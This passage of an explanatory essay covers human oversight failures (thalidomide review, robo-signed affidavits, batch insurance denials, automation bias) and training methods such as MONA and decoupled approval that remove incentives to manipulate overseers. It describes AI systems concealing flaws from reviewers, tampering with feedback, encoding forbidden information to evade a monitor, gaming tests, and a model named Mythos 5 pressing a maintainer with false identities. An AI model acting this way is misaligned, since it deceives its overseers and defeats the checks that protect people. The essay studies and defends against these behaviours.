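The application contained reports from about thirty doctors. Kelsey considered many of them closer to testimonials than to scientific studies, and she asked for better ones. The FDA's chemist, who read German, found mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original research. The FDA's pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Animals absorbed it poorly, so their survival after large doses was weak evidence that it was safe for people.

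In early 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after long use of thalidomide. Joseph Murray, Merrell's representative, knew about the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls with her. She asked Merrell to question the doctors who were testing the drug, which turned up several more cases. She and her colleagues reasoned that a drug that harmed adults within months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug's use only in late pregnancy. The company was unwilling to do a new study but offered to put a warning on the label.

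If Kelsey had accepted the first application, the drug could have gone on sale in November 1960, before she had seen the letter. She did not accept it because she found gaps in Merrell's file, and the delay gave her time to learn from the letter something the file did not contain.

UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes how Merrell's Murray kept phoning, writing to and visiting Kelsey. The company told her that it wanted the drug on the market before Christmas, when sedatives sold best. It also argued that, unlike barbiturates, thalidomide could not easily be used for suicide. Kelsey saw some truth in this but did not think it outweighed the risks. In May 1961 she wrote that Merrell had apparently known of the nerve damage without disclosing it forthrightly, and Murray considered the letter slightly libellous. In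 September the company brought in its own investigators to argue for approval. They stopped criticizing the FDA when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide. Reports had linked the drug to birth defects, including missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its American application the following March.

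Kelsey had the time and institutional support that a checker needs. She had few other applications to review at first, and this one filled only four volumes, while those of later decades filled 150 to 200. Her supervisor joined her in a meeting with Murray, and the agency later put her in charge of a branch. But she had not detected the birth defects, and the news of them from Germany surprised her. If the law had required her to identify the fault before refusing the application, thalidomide would probably have gone on sale.

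Kelsey's refusal did not keep thalidomide away from everyone. Merrell had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for clinical trials, and told some of them they need not bother much with records. When Kelsey asked who was testing it, she received only thirty or forty names. The FDA eventually linked ten births with limb defects to these American supplies, and at least seven others to thalidomide the mothers had obtained abroad. In 1962 Congress strengthened the drug laws, and companies then had to give the FDA safety information before they tested a new drug on people.

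We also remember Kelsey because the drug turned out to be terrible. If it had been safe, she would have kept a useful sedative from patients for more than a year. A reviewer who refuses everything stops every bad drug, so to judge a check fairly, we have to count the good work it lets through. Kelsey did not refuse everything; the other product she received at the same time went on sale.

### Foreclosure papers that nobody read

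American mortgage companies had people to check their foreclosure papers but gave them almost no time to do it. In about half the states, a company must go to court to take a home whose owner has stopped paying. An employee often swears in an affidavit that she has personal knowledge of the debt. Courts routinely decide these cases on the documents alone, so a false affidavit may get no further check.

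Five large companies let employees sign such affidavits without checking them, according to *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) by the US housing department's watchdog, the HUD Office of Inspector General. Jeffrey Stephan, a team leader at Ally Financial, testified that he signed 400 a day, which would leave 72 seconds for each over eight hours.

The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) describes how the bank made it nearly impossible for employees to check the documents they signed. Some signed up to 600 a day. They told management that they could not handle the workload, but in March 2008 management cut the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. The documents arrived at 9 a.m. and had to be signed by noon, and an email encouraged employees to set aside 30 minutes for signing.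 They often had more than 100 to sign, so 30 minutes allowed less than 18 seconds for each.

One manager at Wells Fargo tried to show that her department needed more staff by having her existing staff read and verify every affidavit for two weeks. A backlog built up within days, and her superiors told her to stop. This is better evidence than the signing speeds because it shows that her superiors learned what real checking would require and chose not to allow it.

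The signers also lacked relevant expertise. Wells Fargo gave some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation" only so that they could sign. One had worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, and another on a production line. As a second safeguard, a notary was supposed to watch each person sign the affidavits, but some notaries stamped documents that were still unsigned.

In a 2010 statement quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *Wells Fargo Comments on Foreclosure Affidavits and Mortgage Securitizations*, Wells Fargo said that the problem lay in a final step of its process and that its loan data were sound. It did not believe it had foreclosed on anyone it should not have, but decided to file additional affidavits in about 55,000 pending cases. The Federal Reserve and other regulators partly supported this defence, finding that the borrowers in the files they reviewed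 were seriously behind on their payments.

However, the inspector general found that Bank of America and Chase had sworn to some debts that were unsupported or miscalculated. A borrower can be in default and still owe less than the amount in the affidavit. In February 2012 the US government and 49 states announced a $25 billion settlement with the five companies. If most of the unread affidavits were correct, it was because the companies' records were accurate, since the people signing would not have noticed an error.

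### Batches of insurance claims

Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a system called PxDx to compare the tests and treatments on some bills with the patient's diagnosis. Cigna pays automatically when the two match. When they don't, a Cigna doctor is supposed to decide whether the treatment was medically necessary, as many states require before an insurer refuses payment on medical grounds.

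In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours. Former employees said that the doctors did not see patients' records and signed the denials in batches. Cigna also sent the doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled.

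One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. At that rate, no one would have reconsidered about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials.

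Cigna called the coverage inaccurate. It said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through the system. It also said that the software only matches codes, without AI, and that the doctors have no incentive to deny claims. According to Cigna, denied claims can be resubmitted with a corrected code, and most patients owe nothing extra. The company also said that a doctor individually reviews each mismatch, with no more than 50 sent at a time, as Becker's reports in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

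Limiting the size of a batch doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that denying 50 claims took about ten seconds. But the leaked records don't show how many denials were wrong. A clerical error in the code could explain many mismatches, and we can't infer from van Terheyden's case how common his experience was.

Cigna has also argued in court that it complied with its health plans because its doctors are the ones who use the algorithm. In 2025 a federal judge rejected this reading of a plan that required a medical director to decide what was necessary. He thought it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He was ruling on whether part of the lawsuit could go ahead, so he did not decide whether Cigna's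 doctors had worked this way. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

A checker can see the evidence and still fail to judge it independently. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

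| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists could examine the image themselves and were free to disagree with the system's suggestion. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong answer more than half the time. No patient's health depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than they would be in a clinic. But a real system would probably make fewer mistakes than this one, which could lead radiologists to trust it more.

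AI errors can still mislead doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in some cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no errors.

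One possible remedy is for the radiologist to record her own reading before she sees the suggestion. She may still change her mind, but a second person can then look at the cases where her first reading differed from the suggestion. This takes longer, and a hospital that bought the system to save time may not want to pay for it.

### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examines 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies may then do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use, and by letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task, and that people can actually oversee it, before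 using it. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, much as the law put it on Merrell.

Whether weak oversight is worse than none depends on what would happen without it. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 serious errors a year, and its human reviewer catches 20. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewer prevents 20 errors. If the agency adopted it only because officials promised human review, the promise led to the 80 errors that remain. Green's argument is therefore strongest before an agency has committed to a system. Once the system is in use, removing a poor reviewer without replacing her would usually make things worse.

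Human reviewers may also take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that they absorb the blame and protect the technology. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. The pilots received much of the blame, although automation had left them with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

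Elish's account implies limits on what legal liability can achieve. An engineer who could lose her licence has a strong reason to examine a bridge carefully, but she can do so only if she has the time and the calculations. The threat of liability might have persuaded a Wells Fargo employee who had 18 seconds per affidavit to quit, but it could not have enabled her to check the debt. If the bank could hire someone else to sign, her quitting would not have protected borrowers either.

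### Repeated attempts and second checkers

A check that works well once can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If a checker stops 90% of bad submissions, a planner that makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of getting one through. A designer who can ask ten engineers to approve an unsafe bridge has the same chance if each engineer independently has a 90% chance of refusing.

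Adding a second, equally good checker who decides independently reduces the chance that a bad submission passes from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

The second checker may not decide independently, though. She may see the first checker's approval and assume that the work is sound, much as the radiologists relied on the suggested category. If she copies a fraction *c* of the first checker's approvals and properly checks the rest, a bad submission passes both with probability

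0.1 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.1)

| Approvals the second checker copies | Chance that one bad submission passes | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% |
| A quarter | 3.25% | 28% |
| Half | 5.5% | 43% |
| Four-fifths | 8.2% | 57% |
| All | 10% | 65% |

If the second checker copies only half of the first checker's approvals, the second check loses about 60% of its benefit. An organisation could avoid some of this loss by not telling the second checker what the first decided. That would not help if both relied on the same misleading summary.

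Extra checks also stop good work. If two checkers each wrongly refuse 10% of good submissions, only 81% pass both. Limiting attempts has a similar drawback. With one checker and a limit of three attempts, a planner would get something bad through about 27% of the time instead of 65%, but an honest applicant could run out of chances.

Real attempts are seldom independent. A checker who remembers the last refusal may check more carefully the next time, which lowers the planner's chances. But the planner can learn from each refusal. If its chance of success starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points after every refusal, it has about a 70% chance of succeeding within four attempts (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6).

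Kelsey had to tell Merrell what was missing from its application, because the FDA expected this of its reviewers. An honest company can use such a list to carry out the missing studies, but a planner that cared only about approval could use it to rewrite the file to avoid the same objections. To tell the two apart, a checker would need evidence from outside the file, such as answers from the doctors who had given the drug to patients.

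## Training methods that reduce the reward for influencing people

A planner that rewrites its file after each refusal does so because approval brings it closer to whatever its developers reward. The developers could change the reward so that the planner gains nothing from the checker's decision, instead of relying on her to catch the rewriting. The idea is that handing work to a person can stop a problem from spreading only if the system's reward doesn't depend on what the person does afterwards. Researchers have tested versions of this in *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

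### Three sources of reward

The footbridge planner had time to improve its design, explain the weakness or conceal it. Its developers could reward it for a bridge that works in use, for the engineer's approval, or for doing well in an independent assessment of the design. The assessor would test the design without reading the planner's package and would have no influence on the engineer.

| Option | Reward for a working bridge in use | Reward for the engineer's approval | Reward for assessed quality |
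|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the design | 0.54 | 0.60 | **0.90** |
| Explain the weakness openly | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Conceal the weakness | **0.76** | **0.95** | 0.80 |

Only the assessment favours improving the design. Rewarding the final outcome, like rewarding approval, encourages the system to seek the engineer's approval, because nobody can use the bridge until she approves it. A large enough penalty for bridges that fail would change this.

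The assessment gives concealment and open explanation the same score, so the planner has no reason either to mislead the engineer or to be candid. The assessment also leads to fewer working bridges than concealment would, though a human colleague could make up most of the difference by explaining the improved design openly.

Developers often cannot measure quality without relying on someone's judgement, so several methods keep the human judgement but try to remove the reward for influencing it.

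### Approving actions instead of results

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer considers the likely consequences, but the rating does not depend on what actually happens.

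The overseer could be a manager at the design firm. If he understood what the planner was doing, he would presumably give a low rating to burying the sway calculation, even if the engineer was certain to approve the package. The planner could then predict her response perfectly and still have no reason to exploit it. But if the engineer were the overseer and rated only the package in front of her, the planner would again have a reason to seek her approval.

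The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Christiano imagines an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while its overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, the agent will drive across, because crossing has a 99% chance of being the best action. The overseer needs to rate driving onto a collapsing bridge far below taking an unnecessary detour.

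### Asking about an action the system did not take

If the overseer rates an action after the system has taken it, the action may already have changed the rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a way around this:

1. The system draws two actions independently, using its current probabilities for choosing each action.
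2. It takes one of them.
3. It asks the overseer to rate the other.
4. Training changes the probability of the action that the overseer rated.

Suppose an assistant can write a careful report, which deserves a rating of 5, or alter the rating software, which deserves a 2 but adds 10 to the next rating. Under ordinary training, which rates the action the assistant took, the report gets 5 and the tampering gets 12. Now suppose the assistant picks one of the two actions at random, with equal odds, and carries it out. It then picks again in the same way and asks for a rating of the second pick without carrying it out. Whichever action is rated, tampering has added 10 points half the time, or 5 on average. The report therefore averages 10 and the tampering 7, which preserves the 3-point difference between the ratings they deserve.

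Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, and the agent could change it by pushing them. The researchers counted it as tampering whenever the stored feedback differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average apple score |
|---|---|---|
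| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on approval of each action instead of the total of later rewards. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that gained nothing from tampering. A second version of decoupled approval, with a different learning algorithm, still tampered in 12% of episodes. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

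The simulated overseer was a program trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test how well the method handles human mistakes. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. Persuasion can easily violate this assumption. An assistant that convinces its overseer that awkward calculations belong in an appendix raises his rating of that practice in particular, whereas putting him in a good mood may raise all his ratings equally.

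### Leaving the engineer's decision out of the reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from a causal influence diagram. The developers choose a default action and a variable that the system should not use as a means to its goal. They estimate what value the variable would have had under the default action, then score every other action as if the variable had kept that value while everything else responded normally.

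For the footbridge, the variable could be the engineer's decision and the default could be the planner's standard package, which the engineer approves with probability 0.60. Improving the design then scores 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, while concealment and open explanation each score 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The planner therefore improves the design, but it gets no credit for an honest explanation, as with the independent assessment.

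In one of the researchers' simulations, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push the person into a river. With ordinary training, it does. When the score is calculated with the person's position held at its default, the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it can still respond to changes it did not set out to cause.

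A system with no incentive to influence something can still change it as a side effect. In a second simulation, recommendation systems chose topics for users, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Leaving changes in users' preferences out of the score slowed but did not stop the drift in those preferences, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects on people are mostly harmless.

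### Training one step at a time

Reinforcement learning usually gives an action credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, which can teach a system to set up a trick in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each step, an overseer judges how useful it will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what follows. Training then uses only that step's own reward:

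ordinary training: reward now + rewards from later steps

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of this step

In an example with invented numbers, the planner first chooses a sway test and then designs a bridge to pass it. The overseer rates a demanding test 0.8 and an easy one 0.6. The planner expects a later reward of 0.5 with the demanding test and 0.95 with the easy one. Ordinary training counts both the rating and the later reward, so the planner learns to choose the easy test, which totals 1.55 against 1.30. MONA counts only the overseer's rating, so the planner learns to choose the demanding test.

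One experiment compared ordinary training with MONA. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times and scored each step the same way for both.

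In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made up the data so that an applicant's nationality always indicated the right decision, while their cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its decisions changed. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality. It scored lower than the ordinarily trained model, but about as well as possible without using nationality.

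The third experiment used a small grid. The agent was meant to push one block into a hole, but it could score twice by using another block to obstruct a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original researchers' released data that an ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. That overseer had perfect foresight, so Heath also tried approval from programs that had learned to recognise good behaviour. His best run never cheated, but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He had trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low figure is probably due more to the short training than to learned approval.

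These tasks are simple, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, told Daniel Filan in a 2025 podcast interview that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them, partly because language-model agents were not yet good enough to train in this way.

### When results leak back into the approval

One variation of the loan experiment closely resembles the footbridge handoff. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model, which decided on the loan. They rewarded the summary based on that decision instead of an overseer's judgment. The first model still trained on one step at a time, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which swayed the second model's decision.

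This suggests that a handoff cannot remove the incentive to influence the recipient if the reward depends on what the recipient does next. The recipient was a program, but a human engineer would play the same role in training. If an overseer waits to see whether the engineer approves the package before rating it, the engineer's decision also becomes part of the reward.

This can happen even if the overseer doesn't see the real result. Farquhar and Varma's team suggests he could use a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well each step will turn out. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would expect a high reward and bid high, so the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why they liked it. The team considers it safer for the overseer to ask whether he can see for himself why a step would help.

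### Misleading the overseer

Approval methods can still reward a system for deceiving the approver. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes that training on human feedback can make people more likely to approve incorrect answers. MONA does not remove this incentive within a single step. If the planner writes the whole package in one step and the overseer misses the buried calculation, he may rate the package higher because the design looks sounder.

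In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Christiano accepts that the action an overseer approves of most may be one the overseer misunderstands. He suggests that other AI systems of similar ability could look for misunderstandings and argue against the proposed action, and that weaker systems could look for problems in the approval process beforehand. Both suggestions depend on these systems being honest and able to spot deception. Christiano does not think the problem rules out approval-directed agents, but he would be more comfortable with systems that did not look for clever ways to exploit their users.

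Shorter steps should also help, because they give the system less opportunity to hide something. Lindner recommends making each step as long as possible while keeping it too short for the system to do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not recover from. In the footbridge example, the overseer might approve the list of calculations before the planner writes the summary.

Richard Ngo has argued that an overseer's foresight can also mislead him. For example, if an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, an overseer who imagines the finished book selling well may reward the paragraph without realising that the book would sell because it was effective propaganda. Filan points out that the danger is greatest when the overseer foresees only part of the outcome. An overseer who foresees neither the sales nor the propaganda has no special reason to approve, and one who foresees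 both will disapprove.

Lindner agrees that this could happen but thinks it is unlikely, because the early steps of a bad plan usually look strange and training would have to reward them on their own. That seems reasonable for elaborate plots but is less reassuring for permit applications. A manager who has seen hundreds of applications may sense that a certain layout will get approved without realising that it hides a weakness.

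### Missing a route to the goal

Path-specific objectives don't depend on an overseer noticing deception, but developers need to know how the system's actions affect its goal. Suppose they hold the engineer's decision at its default but forget that the council also reads the package before deciding whether to fund the bridge. If concealment raises the chance of funding from 0.7 to 0.9, concealing the weakness scores 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.9, or about 0.43, and improving the design scores 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.7, or about 0.38, so the planner again conceals the weakness, this time to influence the council.

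Once the developers knew the council's decision mattered, they could hold it at its default too. But they also need to estimate what people would have done under the default action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that when effects unfold over several steps, experiments generally can't establish this without further assumptions. Those assumptions are easier to justify in a simulation, where researchers can rerun the same events with a different action, than in a real permit office.

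### Choosing systems by their commercial results

A firm could train ten planners with MONA and then keep the one that won the most permits. If the planners differed by chance in how often they hid awkward calculations deep in their reports, the firm might pick one that often did so. Training its next planners from that one would bring back the reward for influencing engineers, even though no training step included it.

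In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's recommendation simulation, each system learned to predict clicks, and at regular intervals the best systems replaced the worst. The researchers applied their correction to the score used to decide which systems to keep. A firm could likewise choose between planners by independently assessed quality and ignore how many permits they won.

Its customers might not do the same. A town that wants a bridge will probably prefer the firm whose applications succeed, and that firm will have more money to train its next planner. This selection should be slower than direct training, because choosing between ten planners provides much less information than thousands of rewarded attempts. It can also favour only habits that some of the planners already have, but a planner built on a language model may start with many ways of influencing people.

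### Good plans that an overseer would not approve

MONA may also prevent a system from learning excellent strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder but later considered it brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such moves because the rules of Go define winning exactly. A bridge planner's unusual idea might be equally brilliant, or it might only look successful because the reward is wrong.

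The loss in performance need not be large if overseers can recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves. Farquhar and Varma's team prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do from each point onwards, perfect training with MONA produces a system that earns at least as much reward as the expert. Lindner finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to write one, and expects MONA could produce systems significantly better than people. Filan notes that commentators on the Go match found Move 37 unusual but could see some sense in it. He suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to see how far it could surpass the amateur. This would give a much better idea of the loss than a single move does.

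The MONA paper advised against using the method for current systems. It argued that the harm from undetected tricks was still limited and that developers could usually fix the ones they found. The paper appeared in January 2025, about 18 months before Mythos 5 invented false identities to press a maintainer into accepting malicious code. Developers now have more reason to use MONA despite some loss of performance. But MONA removes only the incentive that comes from rewarding later steps, and a system may still try to influence people because of habits it learned elsewhere in training. The cause of Mythos 5's behaviour is still unclear, so we can't tell whether MONA would have prevented it.
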